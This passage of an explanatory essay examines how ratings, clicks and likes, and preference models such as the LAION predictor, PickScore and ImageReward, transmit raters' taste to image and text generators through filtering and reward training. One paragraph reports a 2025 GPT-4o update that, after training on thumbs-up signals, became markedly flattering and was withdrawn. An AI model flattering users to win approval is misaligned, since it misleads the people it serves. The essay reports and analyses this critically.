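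This is a fairer test than any of the image studies above, because advertisers were assigned at random and the clicks came from real users. Still, Jiang and colleagues point out that clicks are a stand-in for purchases, that high-performing ads may be less creative, and that a platform should also care about the variety of its ads. They did not measure purchases, creativity or variety.

Newer work combines generation with live testing. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), an engagement predictor guided the generation of ads for a field experiment with 50 versions. The best generated ad got 45.1% more engagement than the best human one, although the predictor was too noisy to identify the winner in advance. Comparing the best of each group favours whichever group has more entries, so the figure is weak evidence about the average generated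 ad. *Interactor* (2026) describes a model, trained with reinforcement learning, that writes ad descriptions for a search engine. Its descriptions have been used for most of the search engine's traffic since late May 2026.

### Reddit votes and thumbs-up in text models

Text models have learned from votes for longer than image generators have. For GPT-2 (2019), OpenAI collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes). The votes filtered the training data, much as the LAION score did for Stable Diffusion. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, released in 2023, can be used to train a reward model. It contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments replying to the same post. In each pair, the newer comment has the higher score. Since the older comment had more time to collect votes, the newer one is less likely to have won only because more people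 saw it.

Chat companies get a more direct signal from users' reactions to answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model whose developers predicted many such reactions but ended up using only two, a thumbs-up and the user continuing the conversation. They used these predictions to select training examples. They consider reinforcement learning on user signals an unsolved problem.

OpenAI ran into that problem in 2025 with an update to GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The model became noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company believed that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that limited flattery. People can evidently approve of an answer in the moment without wanting a model that always answers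 that way, and the same could be true of pictures.

### What companies with a feed disclose

Companies that run both a feed and a generator could easily train the generator on users' reactions. Using those reactions to rank the feed only selects among finished images and does not change the generator.

Pinterest's *PinDCO* (2026) uses several months of records of how people reacted to ads to train a model that selects among existing images and layouts for an ad. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), a Pinterest study of reward training for image generators, instead measured human preference with ImageReward, which learned from paid annotators.

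Meta has disclosed the most. *Emu* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company chose images for fine-tuning one of its generators. Automatic filters reduced billions of images to a few hundred million, and further filters, including the number of likes, cut these to 200,000. Human annotators then picked about 2,000. Likes therefore helped determine which images the generator learned from, but as a filter rather than a reward. The click-trained model for Facebook ads did use a reward, but it writes text.

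In its 2025 description of the feed in its Sora video app, OpenAI lists likes, comments and remixes among the signals it uses to recommend videos. It does not say there that it trained the video generator on them. In 2024, Midjourney introduced a personalisation feature that adapts images to an individual user's taste, based on the image pairs that user has ranked and the images they have liked. Midjourney has published little about how it trains the model that all its users share, so it remains unclear whether their likes and clicks affect that model.

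ByteDance, which owns TikTok, describes several reward models in its report *Seedream 2.0* (2025), including one for aesthetics. The models learned from annotators' judgments, and the report doesn't mention likes on TikTok. This omission is weak evidence that ByteDance didn't use likes, since companies have commercial reasons not to describe their training data in full.

Ranking and training may also become harder to separate. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a large commercial system that generates personalised videos. Its reward for user feedback has two parts:

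$$R_{\text{feedback}} = R_{\text{real}} + R_{\text{pred}}$$

The first part comes from actual clicks, likes, saves and purchases. These are rare for any one video, so the second part adds estimates from the models that already rank the platform's feed. The generator therefore learns from the ranking system's predictions as well as from people. The system mainly optimizes for user feedback and only requires video quality and fit with the user's interests to stay above set thresholds.

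### Whether engagement is a better reward

The best argument for using engagement is that it brings in many more people. Picsart's data reflect the behaviour of 1.5 million users. According to Isajanyan and colleagues, HPD v2 relied on 57 annotators, and Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, had about 6,400 users. Khurana and colleagues note that datasets like Pick-a-Pic record the taste of people who make images, whereas likes come from the people who look at them. People's behaviour can also be a better guide than their own predictions or those of experts. The Adobe team cites a study in which marketers' judgments correlated little with the success of ads.

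But influence is less widely spread than the number of people suggests. On Picsart, the most active 10% of users account for about 40% of reuses and the least active half for about 30%, so someone in the first group has roughly seven times as much influence on the counts as someone in the second. The counts still draw on far more people than a few dozen annotators, but these people all edit pictures on Picsart, and their taste may not match that of people who never would.

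Exposure is a harder problem because the platform controls it. It helps to compare images made from the same prompt, require a minimum number of views, or compare ads that differ only in their text, but none of these methods ensures that the two images or texts reached similar people. If a ranking system shows luxury interiors mainly to users who already like them, they will get more likes per view than they would from a random audience, and a predictor trained on those likes will give them higher scores.

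I think the most serious objection to this kind of reward in advertising is that it serves the advertiser, while viewers only supply the data. A click shows that an image caught someone's attention, which a misleading background can do as well as an accurate one. *DiffAuction* (2026) goes further and proposes that several advertisers bid for prominence within a single generated image. A language model estimates how likely people are to click on each product, and the auction selects the version of the image that should earn the platform the most. A generator trained on this signal would learn about viewers' taste only as far as it affects what advertisers will pay.

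## Who gave the ratings behind the widely used scores

Outside advertising and social platforms, few developers have clicks to train on. They mostly use scores that learned from ratings and paired choices, such as the LAION predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and the successive versions of the Human Preference Score. According to the first premise, the people behind these scores are a narrow group. A group of raters can be narrow in several senses:

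- Demographic skew among the raters: some groups, by age, gender, education or country, make up a larger or smaller share of the raters than of the public.
- Small numbers: only a few people took part.
- Concentration: many people took part, but a few of them gave most of the ratings.
- Discarded disagreement: the developers removed raters or ratings that went against the majority.

Ratings can come from too few people, come from a skewed group, or be collected or filtered unevenly, and each problem can occur without the others. The reuse data from Picsart cover 1.5 million people, but all of them edit pictures on the same site. Twenty people picked at random from the whole world would be too few to rely on, but the selection would not favour any group. A large, balanced panel can still produce one-sided data if one member rates ten thousand pictures while the others rate ten each, or if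 the developers keep only the pictures on which everybody agrees. The problems also need different remedies, since recruiting another million people from the same site would fix small numbers but not the skew.

Whether a group of raters is skewed also depends on whom it is compared with. People who use image generators are probably younger than the general public, so raters who are mostly under 40 may resemble them fairly well. Those raters are less likely to resemble the people who see generated pictures in advertisements or the news.

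### Three datasets in one predictor

Taylor and colleagues traced the 428,632 images used to train the LAION predictor to three datasets through LAION's announcement, public code and data, and a ten-minute video in which Schuhmann explains how he built the model.

- AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis) contains the contest photographs from DPChallenge. Computer vision researchers copied them and their votes from the site in 2012, without the members' consent.
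- SAC (Simulacra Aesthetic Captions) contains AI-made images from 2022. Volunteers generated and rated them with a bot on the chat platform Discord.
- LAION-Logos contains web images with ratings by LAION volunteers. LAION collected it to help the predictor judge pictures with text in them.

| | AVA | SAC | LAION-Logos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of all images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
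| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| Ratings (images × average) | about 54 million | about 176,000 | about 40,000 |
| Share of all ratings | 99.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Raters | DPChallenge members, number unknown | 294 | 18 |

Taylor and colleagues had to infer who the raters were, mainly from where they gave their ratings. This inference is fairly safe for SAC, whose documentation describes the participants as largely "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and as mostly open-source AI developers and enthusiasts. It says their taste will lean towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. But this description is also an informed guess, because the dataset's creator did not survey the participants.

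Taylor and colleagues conclude that AVA's voters were probably Western photographers, because DPChallenge, the site where they voted, is in English and less than a third of the world's population was online at the time. The site exists for photography contests, so the voters were almost certainly photographers, but it is less clear that they were Western, since many people outside the West read English and own cameras.

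LAION-Logos has a single sentence of documentation. Taylor and colleagues found the dataset only through an unlisted video in LAION's Discord server, and assume its 18 raters resemble those of SAC.

Raters for the three datasets also answered different questions, though their scores are pooled on the same scale. AVA's voters judged pictures against a contest theme, while raters for SAC and LAION-Logos judged each picture by itself. AVA's compilers found that entries in contests on negative themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores. This doesn't matter within a contest, where all the entries share the theme. But in the pooled data, the winner of a contest on fear could have a lower score than a mediocre picture of a sunset from a more cheerful contest. The predictor can then learn to give frightening pictures low scores, even when the voters thought they were excellent.

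AVA's compilers kept the full spread of votes for each photograph and found that photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional, for example in their technique. The LAION predictor's training used only the average, so a photograph that everyone gives a 5 has the same training score as one that half the voters give a 2 and half an 8.

Schuhmann built the predictor alone. In the video, he says he included each dataset once because this gave the best result to his own "subjective taste". Taylor and colleagues therefore describe the model as designed to one man's taste. I think this overstates his influence, since thousands of the scores came from other people and his choice determined only how much each dataset counted. He also presented the predictor as unfinished and asked others to improve it, but LAION had not released a successor by January 2026.

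### How one rater can outweigh a hundred

His choice of mix still had a large effect, because every image counts once in training, however many people rated it. Suppose the hundred members of a photo club all rate the same 200 street photographs, half in muted colours and half in neon, and give each muted one a 6 and each neon one a 4. Ana, who isn't a member, rates 2,000 other street photographs, split the same way, and gives the muted ones a 4 and the neon ones an 8.

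A simple predictor that knows only whether a picture is muted or neon will learn the average score of each kind. That average depends on what counts equally:

| What counts equally | Muted | Neon | Ana's share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each image | 4.18 | 7.64 | 91% |
| Each rating | 5.82 | 4.36 | 9% |
| Each person | 5.98 | 4.04 | 1% |

If each image counts equally, the predictor gives neon pictures much higher scores, although 100 of the 101 raters prefer muted ones. The club gave ten times as many ratings as Ana, but all for the same 200 pictures, and each picture contributes only one number.

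The LAION data have the same problem in a milder form. SAC and LAION-Logos supplied 0.4% of the ratings but 40% of the images. Contest photos averaged about 210 votes each and Discord pictures about 1.2 ratings, so one Discord rating counted about 175 times as much as one contest vote. The 50 most active Discord raters gave 87.4% of the Discord ratings. If the pictures they rated had about as many ratings each as the others, these 50 people determined the scores of roughly 30% of the images the predictor learned from. On the same assumption, they and the 18 logo raters, fewer than 70 people in all, determined the scores of more than a third of the images.

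One way to express concentration is the effective number of raters:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the ratings that person $i$ gave. If everyone gives the same number of ratings, $N_{\text{eff}}$ equals the number of people. For SAC it is at most about 65, compared with 294 raters, and it is lower if some of the top 50 gave many more ratings than others.

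At least half the images in SAC and LAION-Logos have only one rating, so the score for each of those images is one person's opinion. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of images, but if one person rated that many, that person's habits still affect the scores.

Counting every rating equally would not have been much better, because contest votes would have made up 99.6% of the total and the predictor would have learned almost nothing from the AI-made images and logos. Giving each person equal weight would require knowing who gave each rating, and AVA's vote distributions don't identify the voters.

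### Who chose for the preference models

Asking raters to choose between two images removes the effect of how generously or strictly each person scores. The results still depend on who the raters are, and the best-known models learned from groups of raters with little in common.

Kirstain and colleagues recruited Pick-a-Pic's users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Users needed a Gmail or Discord account. In total, 6,394 users made 968,965 choices, but Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on a smaller set of choices from 4,375 users. They do not report the users' age, gender, country or language.

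PickScore's developers tried to keep a few users or prompts from dominating the data. They initially limited each user to 1,000 interactions, then raised the limit over time. In training, they gave less weight to choices for prompts that occurred often, but a user who writes many different prompts still counts for more than one who writes few. The 500 test pairs all come from different users, so PickScore's accuracy on them is an average over people.

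The "expert" annotators in the same study were friends and colleagues of the researchers. They include the annotators PickScore slightly outperformed and the people who usually preferred the images it selected. That preference in particular is weaker evidence of general appeal than it seems.

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired a very different group of raters through an annotation company. They report that 95.8% of these raters had at least a college education, which would match 23 out of 24 raters or 46 out of 48.

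The raters probably worked in China, although Xu and colleagues don't name a country. The raters received machine translations of the prompts into Chinese, and the phrase "the Chinese cultural environment" appears in their instructions, in a question about nudity. They were also instructed to look up unfamiliar Western terms and artists online.

ImageReward's raters had to put realism and harmlessness above fit with the prompt in most cases. An image that caused psychological discomfort counted as harmful, so raters were supposed to rank it low even if they liked it. ImageReward therefore learned the researchers' policy as well as the raters' preferences.

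The first Human Preference Score was trained on about 25,000 choices by users of Stability AI's Discord server. The second version was trained on HPD v2, a dataset of about 798,000 choices by annotators. Isajanyan and colleagues put the number of annotators at 57, so each made about 14,000 choices on average. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) confuses the two versions, describing version 2 as containing 25,205 choices by Discord users, which matches version 1.

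For the third version, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about its annotators than the other teams' papers do. Women made up 56.13% of them, and 88.95% were between 18 and 40. The largest age group, 21 to 30, made up 38.65%. The annotators included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. But the team writes in the limitations section that they did not collect information about annotators' age, professional expertise or cultural background. The two statements can't both be right, which makes the figures less reliable.

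| Source of the choices | Raters | Who they were | Average comparisons per rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick-a-Pic, as used for PickScore | 4,375 | Volunteers from social media, judging images for their own prompts | 133 |
| HPD v2 | 57 | Annotators | about 14,000 |
| ImageReward | probably 24 | Hired annotators, 95.8% with a college education | about 5,700 |
| HPSv3, new comparisons | not stated | Annotators who passed a test, 88.95% aged 18 to 40 | unknown |

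Even if the figures for HPSv3's annotators are correct, they describe the people behind only 43% of its training pairs. Ma and colleagues also took 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPD v2, 120,000 from ImageReward and 150,000 from choices by Midjourney users on Discord. For the new comparisons, the team used an aesthetic predictor to select the real photographs and kept only the top 10% in each category, so the annotators never saw those it scored lower.

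Researchers also still use the older pools directly. *FestDPO* (2026), a study of how to train fast generators on people's preferences, uses the second release of Pick-a-Pic, with 851,293 pairs. People who answered an invitation on social media in 2023 therefore still influence new research.

Raters can be recruited more broadly. In *Finding the subjective truth*, the data company Rapidata describes collecting votes through mobile apps from people in many regions, with at most three tasks per session. Short sessions should keep a few people from casting a large share of the votes, unless the same people keep coming back. But Rapidata is describing its own product, and people who answer such tasks in an app may differ from those who don't.

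### What happens to disagreement

ImageReward and HPSv3 both tested people who applied to rate images and rejected those who disagreed too often with a reference group. For ImageReward, that group was the researchers and the other annotators. Even after this selection, two ImageReward annotators agreed on only 65.3% of pairs, while two researchers agreed on 71.2%. ImageReward then took its main test prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers. Its accuracy of 65.14% therefore mainly measures how well the model predicts the choices of people who judge images as the researchers do.

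For HPSv3, 20 professional artists judged 600 pairs of images and reached 80% agreement. Applicants to rate images had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs. Someone who agrees with the artists on 80% of such pairs would pass about 63% of the time, and someone who agrees on 65% would pass about 12% of the time. The test therefore screens out attentive people whose taste differs from the artists' as well as careless people.

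Ma and colleagues then had 9 to 19 annotators judge each new pair and trained only on pairs with a "confidence" of at least 95%, although they give the threshold as 90% elsewhere in the paper. In one of their examples, 8 of 9 annotators gave the same answer and the confidence was 98%, so confidence isn't simply the share of annotators who agreed.

A simplified version of the rule shows how much such a filter can change the data. Suppose 70% of people prefer saturated colours and 30% prefer muted ones. Ten people picked at random judge each pair, and the developers keep a pair only if at least nine of them agree. The chance that at least nine choose the saturated image is

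$$0.7^{10} + 10 \times 0.7^{9} \times 0.3 \approx 0.149$$

The chance that at least nine raters choose the muted image is about 0.00014. The developers therefore discard 85% of the pairs, and the saturated image wins in 99.9% of those they keep. A preference that three in ten people hold almost disappears from the data, even though the raters are perfectly representative.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) make this objection to HPSv3 in *Position*. They argue that unconventional taste would show up as disagreement, which the filter removes. The finding about divided votes in AVA supports their argument.

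But some disagreement is just error. In one example from Ma and colleagues, the fastest annotator answered in 1.3 seconds and the slowest in 22.8. Filtering by agreement can't separate hasty answers from unusual preferences, since both appear as votes against the majority.

If developers know who made each choice, they can tell a careless rater, who disagrees with the majority at random, from one with unusual taste, who disagrees in a consistent direction. Pick-a-Pic makes this possible by recording an anonymous identifier for each user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used these choices to fit a separate reward for each of Pick-a-Pic's 631 most active users. Xu and colleagues also accept that a single reward model can't represent the variety of human taste, and suggest training several.

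### Whether other raters would have chosen differently

A skewed pool of raters matters only if people outside it would have judged the images differently. Ma and colleagues ran a comparison that bears on this, although they meant it to test their dataset. They trained the same kind of model on each pool's choices separately and tested it on the other pools' choices. The table shows how often each model predicted the preferred image.

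| Trained on | Tested on ImageReward | Tested on Pick-a-Pic | Tested on HPD v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageReward | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% |
| HPD v2 | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% |

Each model did best on its own pool, but only by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and some of that advantage probably comes from differences in the images and prompts. Pick-a-Pic's users came from Western social media, yet a model trained on the choices of annotators who probably worked in China predicted their choices about as well as a model trained on HPD v2 did. This is evidence against a strong version of the first premise, that each pool has its own taste.

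But the comparison has limits. Many of these pairs come from older generators, and one image often has an obvious flaw, such as a deformed hand, that people with very different tastes can agree on. All the raters were also comfortable online, and the results don't cover groups missing from every pool.

Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Individual Differences*, compared groups of people more directly. They used two datasets that record who gave each rating: PARA, with 31,220 photographs and 438 raters, and LAPIS, with 11,723 artworks and 578 raters. Each picture has about 25 ratings. The researchers calculated how well various characteristics separate people's scores, using an index on which a lower number means clearer separation.

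| Characteristic | Photographs (PARA) | Artworks (LAPIS) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education | 0.461 | 0.423 |
| Photography experience | 0.495 | not measured |
| Age | 0.553 | 0.489 |
| Gender | 0.677 | 0.770 |

Experience with art also separated people's scores, more clearly for artworks than for photographs. If these results also hold for generated images, the balance of men and women among HPSv3's annotators would matter less than the fact that nearly all of ImageReward's annotators had been to college and that AVA's voters were photographers. However, the ranking of these traits may partly reflect how the researchers grouped people. They used five levels of education and only two genders, and dividing people into more groups can separate scores better by chance.

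Different scores also don't always mean different taste. If one group rates every picture a point lower than another group does, both still rank the pictures in the same order.

Chen and colleagues trained predictors on ratings from everyone except one group, then checked how well they ranked the pictures for that group. The rank correlation with the excluded group's average ratings ranged from 0.486 to 0.835 for photographs and from 0.292 to 0.746 for artworks, depending on the group and the model. They conclude that averaging ratings doesn't remove the effect of who the raters are.

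This is probably true, but the lowest figures exaggerate the effect because some of the most distinctive groups were tiny. Photography experts made up only 2% of the PARA data. With about 25 ratings per photograph, that is about one expert rating for every two photographs, so an expert "average" is usually one person's opinion. Individual opinions are hard to predict in any group. One standard predictor in the study had a correlation of 0.875 with average ratings but only 0.570 with individual ratings, even though the same people gave both.

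The result for people with only a high-school education is more convincing because they also stood out in the photograph data. Every group in that data except the photography experts made up more than 7%.

Artworks divided people more than photographs did. The predictor reached 0.570 for individual ratings of photographs but only 0.384 for artworks. A narrow pool of raters may therefore do less harm when a predictor scores photographs of streets than when it scores abstract paintings.

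There is less evidence about culture. LAPIS includes raters of 44 nationalities, but Chen and colleagues don't include nationality in their index, so it is hard to say how much the LAION predictor's scores would differ if its raters had come from Lagos or Jakarta.

Developers could try to fill such gaps by asking a vision-language model to judge pictures as a member of a missing group would. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 such models on aesthetic judgments for people of different genders, ages and education levels. Larger models matched real people's preferences more closely, while smaller ones relied more on stereotypes. Telling a model the person's identity often made the bias worse, particularly in judgments about emotion.

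## How raters' taste passes through filtering and reward training

Votes cast in a DPChallenge contest in 2010 may have changed what Stable Diffusion makes, because they helped set the weights of the LAION predictor. A generator inherits raters' taste when its output shifts toward what a taste predictor scores highly, even though no rater judged that output. The third premise is that generators inherit taste in this way.

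Inherited taste is different from bias already in the web images. Suppose 90% of the mountain pictures on the web are photographs and 10% are paintings. A generator that learns from all of them will make about 90% photographs when the prompt is just "a mountain", without any influence from a taste predictor. If developers filter the images by the predictor's score and the generator then makes 96% photographs, it inherited the extra six percentage points. Measuring this effect requires comparing two versions of the same generator, one trained with the score and one without.

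Other steps in preparing the data can also look like taste. *HiDream-O1-Image* saves each training image as a JPEG and discards those with unusually few bytes per pixel, because such files often have compression damage or too little detail. An abstract painting of a few flat grey fields also makes a small file, so this technical check could remove it regardless of anyone's preference.

### How a cut-off changes the training images

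Schuhmann lists six collections that LAION made by keeping only web images above a certain score. The collections overlap, since every image that scores at least 6 also scores at least 5.

| Lowest score kept | Images left | Share of the 2.37 billion scored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.13% |
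| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Raising the cut-off from 4.5 to 5 halves the collection, while raising it from 5 to 6 removes 98% of what is left.

The meaning of these scores depends on the predictor and its version. According to LAION, the first version gave 43% of the images with English captions a score of 5 or higher, and 15% a score of 6 or higher. With the second version, the shares were 25% and 0.5%. After looking at samples scored by the first version, LAION judged that images above 5 were good and that those below had limited use for training generators. Stable Diffusion's developers used the same cutoff with the second version, where it was much stricter.

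A strict cut-off can turn a small difference in average score into a very large difference in which images are kept. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of photographs and paintings. The photographs' scores average 5.5 and the paintings' 5.0, and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Cut-off | Photographs kept | Paintings kept | Photographs left for each painting |
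| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 | 98% | 84% | 1.2 |
| 5.0 | 84% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 5.5 | 50% | 16% | 3.2 |
| 6.0 | 16% | 2.3% | 7 |
| 6.5 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 17 |

A score of 6.5 is two standard deviations above the average for photographs but three above the average for paintings. On a normal curve, far fewer scores lie beyond three standard deviations than beyond two, so a cutoff of 6.5 keeps a much smaller share of the paintings. A developer who raises the cutoff further will get a mix tilted even more toward photographs.

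The half-point gap is realistic, since the median scores of the Metropolitan Museum's photographs and WikiArt's abstract paintings differ by 0.46. The bell curve is a rougher assumption. It predicts that about a hundred of the 4,968 abstract paintings would reach 6, but none did. In practice, strict cut-offs may therefore exclude a larger share of some kinds of picture than the example suggests.

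These figures describe the training images, and how much of their imbalance reaches the generator's output probably depends on the prompt. The prompt "a mountain" leaves the style open, so the generator follows the mix of styles it learned from. A user who asks for "an abstract painting of a mountain" will get one if enough abstract paintings passed the filter, though it will resemble those that scored best. Schuhmann's announcement describes the filter but doesn't compare Stable Diffusion with a version trained on unfiltered images, so any estimate of the filter's effect on that generator's output is an inference.

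Newer filters often combine several scores. The final training stage of *SeFi-Image* (2026) used about 650,000 images that met minimum scores for aesthetics, composition, clarity of subject and "captionability", meaning how objectively someone could describe the image. The grey-and-red painting might pass on aesthetics but fail on clarity of subject and captionability. It would then be excluded because of the developers' idea of a useful training image more than any rater's taste.

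### What reward training aims for

A filter makes a yes-or-no decision about each image. Reward training changes probabilities by degrees, and in its standard form it aims for this distribution of pictures:

$$p^*(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $p_0(x)$ is the probability that the base model makes it for a given prompt, and $r(x)$ is its reward score. The developers choose $\beta$, a positive number that sets how strongly training keeps the generator close to the base model. The picture's probability after ideal training is $p^*(x)$, and the sign $\propto$ means that the values still need rescaling to add up to 1.

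The formula follows from a trade-off. In the objective that Su and colleagues give for this kind of training, the generator should earn a high average reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero only if they are identical. Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, derive an identity that, for any distribution $p$ the generator might adopt, amounts to

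$$\mathbb{E}_p[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The left side is the average reward minus the penalty. The rescaling constant $Z$ doesn't depend on $p$, so the right side is largest when the last term is zero, which happens when $p$ equals $p^*$.

Suppose the base model draws a fox as a photograph half the time and as a watercolour half the time, and every watercolour scores half a point higher than a photograph. Training multiplies the odds of a watercolour by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. The share of watercolours rises to 73% at $\beta = 0.5$, 88% at 0.25, and over 99% at 0.1. The same scores can therefore shift the mix slightly or make almost every fox a watercolour, depending on the $\beta$ that the developers choose.

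Reward training with a preference model can make the generator's preference stronger than the raters' own. If 60% of raters choose saturated colours over muted ones, an accurate preference model scores saturated pictures 0.41 points higher. At $\beta = 1$, a generator that used to make both equally often would make 60% saturated pictures, matching the raters. At 0.25 it would make 84%, and at 0.1 it would make 98%. The 40% of raters who chose muted colours would then see hardly any, even though the preference model was accurate.

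Black and colleagues trained without this penalty, and Clark and colleagues used it only in side experiments. Without the penalty, training carried to its theoretical optimum would produce a generator that makes only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt. In practice, researchers stop long before that point.

### Training from scores alone

Black and colleagues' method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), treats the making of a picture as a series of small decisions. Each denoising step includes some randomness, so the network effectively assigns a probability to every possible next state of the picture. A round of training goes as follows:

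1. The generator makes 256 pictures, and the software records every denoising step.
2. The taste predictor scores the finished pictures.
3. The software compares each score with the running average for the same prompt.
4. Training makes the steps behind above-average pictures more probable and the steps behind below-average ones less probable.

The next round starts with new pictures from the changed generator. In symbols, the basic version moves the generator's weights $\theta$ in the direction

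$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\Big]$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $x_t$ is the picture with $t$ steps still to go, and $x_0$ is the finished picture. If one wolf in ten happens to come out as an ink drawing and the drawings score higher, the steps that lead to ink drawings become slightly more probable in each round, until drawings are the norm.

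The method uses only a number from the predictor, so image file size can serve equally well as the reward. According to Clark and colleagues, the aesthetic results in the original paper came from faulty code. With the fault corrected, the method reached an average LAION score of 7.4 after the predictor had scored 50,000 pictures.

The change also spreads beyond the training prompts. Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts about 45 animals, then tested it on 38 other animals and 50 everyday objects, such as toasters. Scores rose strongly for the new animals and somewhat less for the objects. A generator can therefore apply a rater's taste to subjects that were in neither the ratings nor the reward training.

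A change of style after reward training is not enough to show that the style came from the raters, even when it looks as clearly inherited as the drift from naturalistic animals to artistic drawings. In another experiment, Black and colleagues used a reward that had nothing to do with taste. A vision-language model described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched a prompt such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Nearly all the pictures still became more cartoon-like. The researchers suggest this happened because web images of animals doing human things are mostly cartoons, or because the describing model recognises simple cartoons more easily.

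### Training through the score

Clark and colleagues offer better evidence because they changed only the score. Their method, DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning), uses both the score and how a tiny change in any of the generator's weights would affect it. Software can calculate that effect because the generator and the taste predictor are both neural networks. The calculation works backward from the finished picture's score through the picture and the denoising steps. Training then moves all the weights in the direction that raises the score, which is called following the gradient.

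DRaFT worked poorly when it went back through all 50 steps, because the gradients became enormous, and much better when it went back through only the last step or the last few. The training still affected the whole process of making a picture, since the same network runs at every step. DRaFT raised the LAION score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. The smaller experiments used about 8,000 generated pictures and took an hour and a half on four of Google's AI chips, so giving a generator a new taste takes very little computing.

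The team trained Stable Diffusion on the same animal prompts separately with the LAION predictor, PickScore and the second Human Preference Score (HPSv2), and the resulting pictures were quite different. Training with HPSv2 generally produced more colourful and less photorealistic pictures. The base model had learned from the same web images in each case, so those images can't explain the differences.

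A second comparison gives a rough idea of how much HPSv2 and PickScore have in common. The base model's pictures averaged 0.270 on HPSv2. Training on HPSv2 itself raised the average to 0.354, and training on PickScore raised it to 0.287, about a fifth of the gain. That fifth may reflect quality that both groups of raters recognise. The rest may reflect the particular taste of HPSv2's annotators or errors in HPSv2 that training exploited.

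Clark and colleagues stored the new taste in a separate set of weights added to the original ones. Users can weaken its effect by multiplying those weights by a number below 1, or combine the weights trained on two different scores. For a larger model, the researchers trained on a sum of three scores, with PickScore multiplied by 10, HPSv2 by 2 and the LAION predictor by 0.05. The scores' gradients differ greatly in size, and the researchers chose these multipliers by looking at the results of a few settings, so their own taste influenced the mix, as Schuhmann's influenced the LAION data.

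These experiments probably understate the LAION predictor's total influence. Black et al. and Clark et al. both started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose makers had used the predictor to choose training images, so it had already influenced the "before" pictures in their comparisons.

### Searching the noise and keeping the best

Developers can also leave the generator's weights alone and look for starting noise that leads to a high score. In noise optimization, the software makes a picture from random noise, scores it, and calculates how a small change in each number of the noise would change the score. It then adjusts the noise to raise the score, makes the picture again, and repeats. ReNO, a 2024 method for one-step generators, works this way. According to Kim and colleagues, its reward combines ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP's measure of fit to the prompt. The search is slow with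 a generator that needs 50 steps. When Clark and colleagues ran 20 rounds of a similar method on Stable Diffusion, each picture took about 60 times as long as usual.

Best-of-n selection is simpler still. It generates n pictures, without using scores to guide the search, and keeps the one that scores highest. Its effect on style depends on n. Suppose a prompt yields photographs and watercolours equally often, and the watercolours score half a point higher on average, with the same spread as in the filtering example. The highest-scoring picture is a watercolour 74% of the time with four pictures, 86% with sixteen and 97% with 800.

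Kim and colleagues compared several such methods on SDXL-Turbo, a fast one-step generator, with the LAION score as the reward.

| Method | Generator runs per picture | Average LAION score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No selection | 1 | 5.34 |
| Best-of-n selection | 800 | 5.71 |
| Noise search without gradients | 800 | 5.75 |
| Noise search with gradients | 800 | 5.95 |
| One learned correction to the noise | 2 | 5.46 |
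| Learned correction, then the best of 50 | 100 | 5.95 |

The researchers' own method is the learned correction. A small addition to the generator learns in advance how to improve any starting noise, so a developer does most of the search once instead of repeating it for every picture.

Choosing the best of 800 pictures raised the average score by less than 0.4 points. Reward training has produced average scores above 7, although with other generators and prompts. Selection can only pick from what the base model already makes, while training can lead to pictures the base model would almost never produce. Selection therefore limits how much of the raters' taste reaches users, but it also protects them from some strange results.

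### When the score rises and the pictures get worse

Over-optimization means the score keeps rising while the pictures get worse or stop matching the prompt. Ban and colleagues saw this when they trained FLUX.2 [dev], a current generator, on PickScore and, separately, on their own preference model, built from Arena votes. Both scores kept rising during training, but the quality of the pictures soon levelled off and then fell.

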